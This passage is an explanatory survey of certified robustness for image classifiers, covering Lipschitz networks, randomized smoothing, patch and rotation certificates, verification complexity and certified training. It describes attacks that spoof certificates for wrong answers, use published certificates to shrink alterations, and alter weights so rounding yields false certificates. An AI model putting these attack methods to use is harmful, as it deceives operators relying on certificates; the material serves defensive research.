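| LipNeXt | 256 million | plus generated | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | plus generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

A clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to that of ordinary networks (over 95%), so the loss of accuracy at the smallest radius is now modest. Larger radii remain difficult. When LipNeXt was trained without generated pictures, making it four times larger reduced certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small training set. With generated pictures, doubling its size added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at either radius. Smoothing with a diffusion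 model still achieves higher certified accuracy, 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, with the help of extra real pictures.

A Euclidean certificate also gives limited protection under the maximum norm. BRONet trained without generated pictures classified only 21.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a maximum-norm attack at 8/255. Changing every colour value by that much moves a picture a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, four times the largest radius in the table.

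Developers still have to choose between accuracy and robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which extends Lipschitz certificates to networks that label every pixel, lists explicit control over this trade-off among the method's benefits. More training data eases the trade-off, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

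## The case that certificates protect against the wrong thing

Interval bounds, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz limits all produce the same kind of certificate. Some security researchers accept the proofs but doubt that they make systems much safer. They argue that real attackers have no reason to stay inside the certified ball, that a stable answer can still be wrong, and that certificates can help attackers and mislead users.

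### Attackers outside the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see. They did not find a convincing one. The attackers they did find had much more freedom:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Any version that keeps the content | Someone illegally streams a boxing match and crops or re-films the video to get past a copyright filter |
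| Anything that looks unsuspicious | A banned person wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance |
| Anything that delivers a message | A spammer draws an advertisement from scratch so that a filter will miss it |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Papers on small alterations often gave the example of a self-driving car misreading a subtly changed stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

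The ball doesn't even describe invisible changes well. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice, but where black meets white, the shift turns some black pixels white, which is the largest change possible under the maximum norm. Euclidean certificates protect little against changes measured in this norm. According to a formula from Cullen and colleagues, a Euclidean radius R guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only R/√d for a picture with d colour values. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about two steps on the 0–255 scale if the attacker changes every value.

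The best MNIST defence of the time was an adversarially trained network meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the maximum norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested it with attacks that could exceed that limit. They could fool the network on every picture by altering only the background, leaving the digit legible. They also drew randomly placed straight lines across the digits, using no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. A certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered either attack.

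The simplest attack is to submit ordinary pictures until the network gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such pictures makes this easier, so Gilmer and colleagues recommended assuming that such a defence makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed. He thought that the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them, and that developers should estimate how often they would face an attacker. In one comparison in the paper, a model trained to resist attacks was a better choice than an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

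The same calculation works for certified networks. Suppose that an ordinary network has clean accuracy a and always fails under attack, while a certified network has clean accuracy c and certified accuracy r. The certified network gets more pictures right if the share of pictures that come from an attacker is above

(a − c) / (a − c + r)

The threshold is about one half for the 2018 IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the network misclassified so many unaltered pictures. It is about 3% for the largest LipNeXt network of 2026 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The objection about lost accuracy is therefore much weaker than it was, but only when attackers' changes stay within a very small ball.

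### The ball as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues agree that attackers have other options, but they defend stability in a small ball as a minimum requirement. They argue that if a meaningless change can flip a network's answer, the network must be relying on something unrelated to what the picture shows.

They also argue that nothing more general can be certified yet. A proof needs a formal definition of which pictures should get the same answer, and nobody has one, which is the specification problem that Kohli and Christiano had raised. A developer could train a second network to judge whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, making the proof worthless.

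This is a good reason to test for small-ball stability. The evidence conflicts on whether a network that passes the test is also safer against other attacks. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which training against small-ball attacks also helped against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite a study in which the MNIST defence failed against small changes measured by other norms. They add that the 2014 paper with the panda treated the ball as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions trained directly for the ball, and they did not seem to carry over.

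Mangal and colleagues also reply that a proof does end the contest between attacks and defences within its threat model. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of the field lends this some support. They counted 18 published defences that later tests, within the standard rules, had shown to be weaker than reported. A sound certificate would have prevented those overestimates.

### Stable but wrong

Certificates can cover wrong answers. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies this classifier to a radius of about 0.34 on every input, including random noise, although its answers carry no information.

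This trick can't inflate published results, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 10%. But the operator of a deployed system sees only an answer and a certificate, with no correct label to check the answer against.

An attacker can exploit this. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that makes a network misclassify a picture and issue a certificate for the wrong answer. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack searches for an alteration that makes the network give a chosen wrong label to hundreds of noisy copies of the picture. It penalises alterations that shift the average colour, differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, or affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting alterations mostly lighten and darken the picture smoothly,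 so they can be large in distance and still look natural. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

| Test set and noise level | Average radius, unaltered pictures | Average radius, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
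| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers got larger certificates than the answers for unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, they got only slightly larger certificates at the lowest noise level and no larger ones at the others, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes per picture, and a fuller search might have found larger certificates. They also attacked networks trained with a variant of IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the larger networks, about 33% of attacked pictures received a certified wrong answer, while only about 29% of unaltered pictures received a certified correct answer.

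The spoofed certificates are valid, but each one covers only pictures close to the altered one, which the attacker has moved further than the certified radius from the original. Checking pictures as they arrive works only if the attacker stays within that radius, and an operator can't tell from the certificate whether the attacker did. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is more informative than its presence.

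### Training, evaluation and use

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "certified" for three different activities, which Mangal and colleagues separate:

- During training, a developer uses a bound, or some rougher method, to make later proofs easier. This guarantees nothing until someone runs a verifier on the result.
- At evaluation, a developer runs a verifier on a labelled test set to measure certified accuracy.
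- At the moment of use, the system runs a verifier on each incoming picture and rejects any picture that fails, or sends it to a person.

Cullen and colleagues' objection applies mainly when the system is in use, because during evaluation the developer knows the correct labels and knows that nobody has altered the pictures. Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz networks during use because of their speed, but an attacker can still submit pictures that fail the check, which makes the system less useful without causing a certified error.

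### What a certificate gives away

A certificate also tells an attacker where not to look. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack around this:

1. While the network still gives the original answer, compute the certificate for the current picture. No alteration within that radius can succeed, so jump just beyond it.
2. Once the answer changes, compute the certificate for the altered picture. The wrong answer is stable within that radius, so move back towards the original by almost that much, and repeat.

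For example, if the altered picture is a distance of 1.4 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move it back to just over 1.1 and know that it will still fool the network.

The new attack succeeded about as often as a standard one against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 (91% and 92%). Its median alteration was 10% smaller, and it took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, its median alteration was 44% smaller, but it succeeded on only 63% of pictures, compared with 82% for the standard attack. The medians cover only successful attacks, so some of the difference may come from the new attack failing on difficult pictures, which its median then excludes.

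The attack doesn't break any certificate. Publishing certificates makes attacks easier only outside the certified radius, and on CIFAR-10 the attack's alterations were typically about 56% larger than that radius. Cullen and colleagues advise developers to release only the predicted class, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can calculate the certificate. Secrecy is a weak remedy, though, because an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the certificates directly, and others may be able to build an imitation of it.

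In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues also worry that people who hear a model has a "certified guarantee" may drop other precautions, and that the result would be "security theater". To the reply that some protection is better than none, they answer that complacency could cancel the benefit. They compare this to differential privacy, where a mathematical guarantee can turn into advertising material. Their prediction about how people will behave is plausible, but it has much less evidence behind it than the technical objections.

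### Certificates for patches

Researchers have also tried to certify robustness to changes more like those attackers make. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces a small region of the picture, as a sticker would. The attacker can change those pixels by any amount, so a certificate for a maximum-norm ball doesn't help.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that works with any image classifier. It uses a set of blank rectangles, called masks, placed so that at least one completely hides any patch up to a given size. A picture is certified if the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks.

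This works because, wherever an attacker puts a patch, one of the masks hides it completely. The answer under that mask is right and stays right whichever second mask the defence adds. If the answer under another mask is wrong, adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. The defence therefore looks for a mask under which the answer stays the same no matter which second mask it adds, and returns that answer.

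*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than one point below that of the undefended network. The paper's own method is faster and is reported to have certified 75.5%. But the paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every possible patch. They do not prove that the vote among the masked copies returns the right class, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure to rely on.

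These certificates assume the developer knows the maximum patch size, and they need a network that can cope with masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign pictures with two normally trained networks. Training the networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Each picture took 666 runs of the network. The experiment used only digital patches, not printed stickers on real signs.

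PatchCleanser's certificate is also of little use for checking pictures as they arrive. If a picture already has a patch that fools the network, masking the patch changes the network's answer, which rules out a certificate. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing combinations of up to four masks. The method returned the correct answer with a certificate for 35.1% of ImageNet pictures in which a 16-pixel-wide patch had fooled the underlying network. The guarantee assumes that each picture is either clean or has a single patch within the size limit. If the network would have misclassified the clean picture, the wrong answer can still get a certificate.

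### Certificates for rotations and camera angles

Rotating a picture by a few degrees can move it far outside any useful ball, but the angle alone determines the result, so a verifier can limit the angle instead of each colour value. For each colour value, it finds two straight lines, plotted against the angle, that enclose the true value at every permitted angle, and it passes these limits through the network. Unlike separate intervals, the lines preserve the fact that all the colour values depend on the same angle.

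In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA improved this approach for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They report that their open-source tool, Super-DeepG, is more precise and more efficient than earlier ones. Such a certificate covers only the transformations and ranges that the developer lists in advance. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports that earlier methods linking colour values to a geometric setting handled only two-dimensional changes, and extends them to the distortions that appear when a camera views a flat surface from a new position.

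The geometric certificates support Mangal and colleagues' claim that work on small balls provides tools for other threats. They also show that those tools require someone to describe the change with a few numbers. Nobody can do that for "any picture that still shows a stop sign", or for a picture that a spammer draws from scratch.

### Use in practice

Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences "are not widely adopted", although companies were deploying models that attackers could fool. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification projects remained at low levels of technology readiness. None of these papers documents a deployed product that relies on certificates. The patch results come from standard test sets, and Airbus's part in Super-DeepG is evidence that the aircraft industry is interested, but not that the method has been used in an aircraft.

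A company adopting certificates would also struggle to choose a method. Cullen and colleagues note that the annual verification competition compares, under the same conditions, verifiers that compute bounds, but leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Research papers rarely compare how much memory and computing time the different methods need. A company can spread smoothing's many runs across all its processors, while bound propagation can need so much memory that it limits the size of the model.

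## Whether loose bounds are a temporary obstacle

Even inside the small balls that certificates cover, every verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. The researchers who trained against loose bounds in 2018 hoped that tighter bounds and more computing would close the gap between actual and proven robustness. But the gap has several causes, and more computing helps with only some of them.

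### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues, who built the exact tool Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. In this case a solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. Finding one, or showing that none exists, may take time that grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

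The proof turns a logic problem into a network. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause one hidden unit:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

Each clause's unit outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails, so the sum over all clauses counts the failures. The network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Two more units per variable detect these, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input solves the logic problem if the clause sum and the sum of these differences are both zero, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and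 colleagues, 2025) describes 100 networks built this way. They help catch faulty verifiers because their designer knows the right answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless all NP-complete problems turn out to be easy, no verifier can be fast on every network, but this does not rule out one that is fast on the networks people use. The difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. One of the competition's test sets comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more units that can be either on or off inside the ball. This makes the same property harder to prove.

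### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound turns a loose bound into an exact method. The verifier first computes an ordinary bound. If that bound is too loose to prove robustness, the verifier picks a hidden unit that could be on or off and bounds the two cases separately. In each case the unit is linear, because it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the bound gets tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

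In the earlier example, interval bound propagation (IBP) could not prove that the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive for x between −1 and 1, because intervals gave a worst case of −0.5. Intervals are enough if the verifier splits the problem into two cases, with the first unit on or off. If it is on, x lies between 0 and 1, the second unit is off, and the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If it is off, x lies between −1 and 0, and the margin is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5.

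Thirty splits can produce more than a billion cases, but verifiers avoid most of them because a good bound often settles a case before it needs further splitting. When the bounds are too loose to do this, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more splits in the same time.

A poor choice of which unit to split can create exponentially many subproblems, according to Swisa and Katz (2025) in *Learning to Split*. They used reinforcement learning to train a system that chooses splits based on its experience of earlier problems on the same network, and this substantially reduced the average verification time. The standard rule in recent work is to try splitting several candidate units and compare the results before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies putting more effort into this choice, which can also produce tighter bounds.

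### What current verifiers can settle

The best-performing verifier is α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois and several other universities. It won the annual competition in 2025 and 2026. Its bound resembles Wong and Kolter's backward pass, but it searches for the slopes (α) that give the tightest result instead of fixing the slope for each unit. It also builds the conditions from each split into the bound (the β part) and runs on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues observed that by 2025 the leading tools were all converging on this combination of fast bounds and case splitting.

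The table shows some of the competition's networks. The VGG-16 limit is an average, from the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Input values that may vary | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
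| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole picture | 20 minutes |

The collision-avoidance networks are a fair measure of progress. They have only 300 hidden units each, yet in 2017 their verification problems took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. On the main track in 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437.

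These totals don't show what share of ordinary pictures a verifier can handle, because the people who propose the problems select them. For the vision transformers, they removed pictures already verifiable with a simpler bound and those on which an attack succeeded. For CIFAR-100, they used networks trained with a bound from the same family as the verifier's. VGG-16 is a large network, but it accounts for only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel.

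Melis and colleagues provide a harder test. They ran α,β-CROWN on five networks, two for CIFAR-10 (including the adversarially trained one), two for MNIST and one for Tiny ImageNet. It had up to 1,000 seconds for each of ten pictures per network, and none of the fifty attempts produced a proof. Fifty failures are stronger evidence than the ten on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network alone, although networks for the same test set presumably received the same pictures, so the failures may not be independent.

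The result for MNIST at radius 0.1 is the most surprising, because researchers often treat this setting as solved. The adversarially trained network still classified 98.97% of the digits correctly under attack, so it is probably robust on nearly all of them. A second network of the same design, trained partly against interval bounds, had a certified accuracy of 98.53%. The task, layers and verifier were the same, and the two networks withstood attacks about equally well, so only the second was provable because training had found different weights for it.

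Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos write in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that complete verifiers have become considerably more efficient, but often still cannot settle difficult properties with a reasonable amount of computing.

### The convex barrier

Branch and bound would need fewer splits if its starting bounds were tighter. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues measured how much tighter the bounds from most fast verifiers could get. These verifiers enclose each hidden unit separately in a convex set. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is a triangle, so no verifier of this type can get tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every unit.

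Salman and colleagues solved that program exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some for robustness. They also used linear programs to find the limits on each hidden unit's value, which other methods only estimate. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The optimal bound still did not significantly narrow the gap between what existing fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break.

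Some of that gap could come from attacks that missed counterexamples, but some of it comes from the loose bound. Raghunathan and colleagues' later semidefinite relaxation certified most images as robust on a network where the triangle relaxation certified none.

Their two-unit example shows where the precision goes. The outputs of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) add up to at most 2ε, but the triangles allow 3ε. No cleverer choice of lines can improve on this, because each triangle is already as small as possible. The error comes from treating the units separately, which lets both be high at once. One extra condition on the pair removes it:

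h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε

Since x₁ is at most ε, the sum is at most 2ε, which is exact.

Conditions on groups of units therefore get past the barrier, but a verifier has to choose which groups to use, because a layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* took this approach in 2019, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) is a recent example. α,β-CROWN adds similar conditions, known as cutting planes, while it splits the problem into cases.

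The semidefinite relaxation also gets past the barrier, but it is far too slow for training and usually still too loose for networks with several layers. Branch and bound always gets past the barrier given enough time. The barrier is permanent for bounds that treat units one at a time, which are the bounds fast enough to use in training.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In 2018, training with interval bounds beat training with tighter relaxations for most perturbation radii, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report that the best methods of 2026 still use interval bounds.

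In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and colleagues argued that tightness is only one of the properties of a bound that matter for training, along with continuity and sensitivity. Continuity and sensitivity matter because training changes the weights in small steps and relies on each step having a small, predictable effect on the loss.

The bounds from CROWN, a popular tight relaxation, can jump when a network's weights change only slightly. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. CROWN bounds the output h from below with the line h ≥ z if u is larger than −l, and with h ≥ 0 otherwise. Let u = 1. When l is −0.99, CROWN uses the first line, and the lower bound on h is −0.99. When l is −1.01, it uses the second, and the lower bound is 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by almost a whole unit, and the jump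 can't be predicted from the slope of the loss. Interval bounds don't jump this way because they don't switch between two lines.

Sensitivity is how sharply the loss reacts to changes in the weights. In the tighter relaxations, the lines that bound each unit depend on that unit's limits, which depend on all the earlier layers. Changing one early weight therefore changes both the lines throughout the later layers and the numbers that pass through them. The interval calculation uses each layer's weights once, in a simple way, so its loss is easier to reduce.

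Jovanović and colleagues found strong experimental evidence that these two properties explain the paradox. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse. Melis and colleagues cite a related finding that training with intervals, unlike training with other relaxations, tightens a network's interval bounds.

Developers have since moved even further from tight bounds. The leading methods mix an interval bound with the result of an attack, and the mixture is no longer a valid upper limit on the worst case. This is safe because the certificate comes from a verifier that runs after training. Tighter bounds are very useful at that stage. (For the accuracy these methods reach, see "Whether certified training kept improving".)

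### Two theorems about intervals

If training with interval bounds produces the best networks, it matters whether networks that can be certified with intervals can do everything other networks can. Two theorems on this question seem to contradict each other.

In 2020 Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that interval bounds can in principle be as tight as desired. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and has tight interval bounds. For every box of inputs, the bounds on the network's output are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum over that box.

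Mirman, Baader and Vechev then proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2022) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

The theorems are compatible because the first is about building a network to suit a requirement stated in advance, while the second is about finding a requirement that defeats a network already built.

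An example makes this concrete. Take three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. The middle one belongs to class A and the outer ones to class B. The classes can be robust at any radius below 1. Let the network answer A whenever this margin is positive:

0.1 − ReLU(x − 0.9) − ReLU(−x − 0.9)

The margin changes sign at exactly −1 and 1, so the answer at 0 is stable at every radius below 1. Interval analysis allows for both units being high together, so it proves stability only up to 0.95. Replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.01 and 0.99 raises the provable radius to 0.995. For any radius below 1, interval analysis can prove stability for some network of this form, but each network leaves a small range of radii at which the answer is stable and the analysis cannot prove it. The impossibility theorem shows that no other design avoids this.

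The theorem is not very limiting for image classifiers, because a developer usually picks one radius in advance and can train for it. Mirman and colleagues also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points, all at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof. This limitation applies even when the radius is chosen in advance, but adding layers removes it.

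The positive theorem also gives little reason for optimism in practice. Its construction builds the function from small bumps on a grid, and a grid with only two positions for each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values has about 10⁹²⁵ points. The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that one of manageable size exists for photographs or that training would find it.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic

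Both theorems, and nearly all verifiers, deal with networks that compute with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this rounding. They argue that proving a property of a deployed network is computationally much harder than proving it for the exact version, because the order of operations can vary from run to run.

One might hope that loose bounds provide some protection here. A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the true radius, and the slack might absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and does its own calculations without rounding. Murray looked for false certificates in three ways:

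- On ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a search over all possible inputs found false certificates, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less.
- On the same networks, a search among ordinary image files at the usual radii found none.
- On networks with deliberately altered weights, the search among ordinary image files did find false certificates at the usual radii.

Murray altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. But single-precision numbers close to a million come in steps of 0.0625, so rounding destroys much of the information in those units. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. At least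 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates issued.

This problem therefore probably doesn't affect published accuracy figures for honestly trained networks, but it could affect a buyer who receives a network and its certificates from a stranger. Murray's remedy is to calculate separately how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball, and to require that much extra margin. The new check takes milliseconds per picture and, except on CIFAR-10, lowers certified accuracy only slightly. GPUPoly, an older verifier that allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the test networks in single precision, because the large allowance for its own rounding errors loosened its bounds.

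Rounding has also caused disputes in the competition. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample has to work without any tolerance, in a fixed software environment, before it can overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since inputs very close to the boundary may still fall on the other side of it when the software changes.

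A proof can also describe a different network from the one in use, because verifiers usually work on an exported copy, and the export may change details such as how the network pads the edges of a picture. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Other tools can still search for the bounds, but Lean checks their results against that one definition. The proof does not cover the fast graphics-processor code that runs the network.

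### AI systems that write verifiers

AI systems have begun to do some of this work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding tool Claude Code to create a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second of thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, ahead of NeuralSAT and other tools that research groups had developed over several years. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Most of Vibecheck's techniques were already known, including interval-like bounds, adjustable slopes and integer programming, but its creators think its fast case-splitting program may be new.

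Language models have also found new bounding rules. A verifier needs a rule for each kind of operation in a network, like the triangle for a ReLU, and experts usually derive these by hand. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had a language model propose rules and a solver check whether each one holds for every possible input. When a rule failed, the model tried again, using a counterexample and a score for how wrong the rule was. With this method, the open model Llama 4 Maverick found a valid rule for HardSigmoid, a function with two bends. The literature had no generally valid rule of the type they wanted for this function. Murray developed the main ideas of the rounding analysis in discussion with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and used both tools to write the machine-checked proofs.

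AI can shorten the time it takes to build a good verifier, and it may find better splits or joint conditions than people have. These improvements would let verifiers settle more networks in the same time. They would not remove the convex barrier, which is a mathematical limit on one type of bound. A verifier that was fast on every network would also make it possible to solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

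AI-written verifiers also make it more important to check the answers. The competition generally accepts a tool's claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a counterexample. One set of test problems has counterexamples hidden in every network, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it irrelevant who or what wrote the verifier.

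## Whether certified training kept improving

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds and certified 32.04% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255 and 50.02% at 2/255. By 2026, the best ReLU networks had improved slightly at 8/255, to 35.84%, and much more at 2/255, to 65.08%. Most of the work in between tried to recover the accuracy lost through interval training.

### Steadier interval training

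CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, is related to Wong and Kolter's method but faster. It takes the limits for the hidden units from interval bound propagation (IBP) and makes a backward pass only from the output. This is enough to find the true minimum of the earlier example, the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, because the interval limits are exact before the first ReLU layer. In deeper networks the interval limits are loose, which loosens the final bound too.

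Training starts with the tighter bound and moves gradually to plain intervals:

bound used = β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound), with β falling from 1 to 0

The tighter bound stabilizes early training, and training later switches to interval bounds because they are easier to train against (see "Whether loose bounds are a temporary obstacle").

In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues dealt with the early instability by changing the network's starting weights. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear layers widened ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. A ReLU layer roughly halves them if its inputs are spread evenly around zero. Even if each linear layer widened ranges only tenfold, seven of them with six ReLU layers between them would make the ranges about 156,000 times wider.

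Shi and colleagues drew the starting weights from a narrow bell curve to keep the ranges from growing too large. They added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input, and penalised networks whose ranges grew too fast or whose units were too unevenly split between on and off. Earlier interval training had raised the radius over hundreds of passes through the data, but the new method needed far fewer. It certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 8/255. Later work kept most of the method and changed the loss.

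### Bounding a small box

Müller and colleagues stopped trying to bound the whole ball during training. Their method, SABR, bounds a small box around a point where an attack does well:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and set the box's radius to τ = λε.
2. Run an attack in the full ball around the picture x and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. If the box around that point would stick out of the ball, move its centre inwards until it fits.
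4. Pass the box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting worst-case scores.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training. As λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

In the example, ε = 1 and the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. Take λ = 0.25 and suppose the attack ends at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5. The box has radius 0.25, so its centre moves to 0.75 to keep it inside the ball, and it covers the values from 0.5 to 1. On this box, the first ReLU lies between 0.5 and 1, and the second is always off. IBP therefore gives a minimum margin of 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5, which is exact, compared with −0.5 on the full interval.

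The calculation ignores every x from −1 up to 0.5. That does no harm here because the network is symmetrical. But suppose the margin were 1.5 − ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x). An attack that started at a positive x would still end at x = 1, and SABR would still compute 0.5. However, the margin at x = −1 would be −0.5, so the network would give the wrong answer there.

SABR's loss is therefore not an upper limit on the worst case, and neither are the losses of the later methods below. The certificates are still sound, because a verifier checks the whole ball after training. If the loss is misleading, though, the verifier may be able to certify few pictures.

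The smaller box leaves the network more freedom. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues counted how many hidden units were on for a typical picture, and how many the interval bounds could not fix as on or off across the ball:

| Training | Units that are on | Units that might switch |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Adversarial | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network uses nearly as many of its units as the adversarially trained one, but few of them make a proof harder. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) supports this explanation. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the tightness of the bounds depended mainly on the size of the box used in training. A large box produced almost exact bounds, but robustness generally did not require bounds that tight.

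SABR needs a strong verifier, however. As Müller and colleagues lowered λ, the share of inputs they could certify with plain intervals soon fell sharply, even though they had trained the networks with intervals. With a verifier that splits the problem into cases, the share rose at first because the networks had become more accurate, then fell too when λ was too small.

### Intervals for the first layers, attacks for the rest

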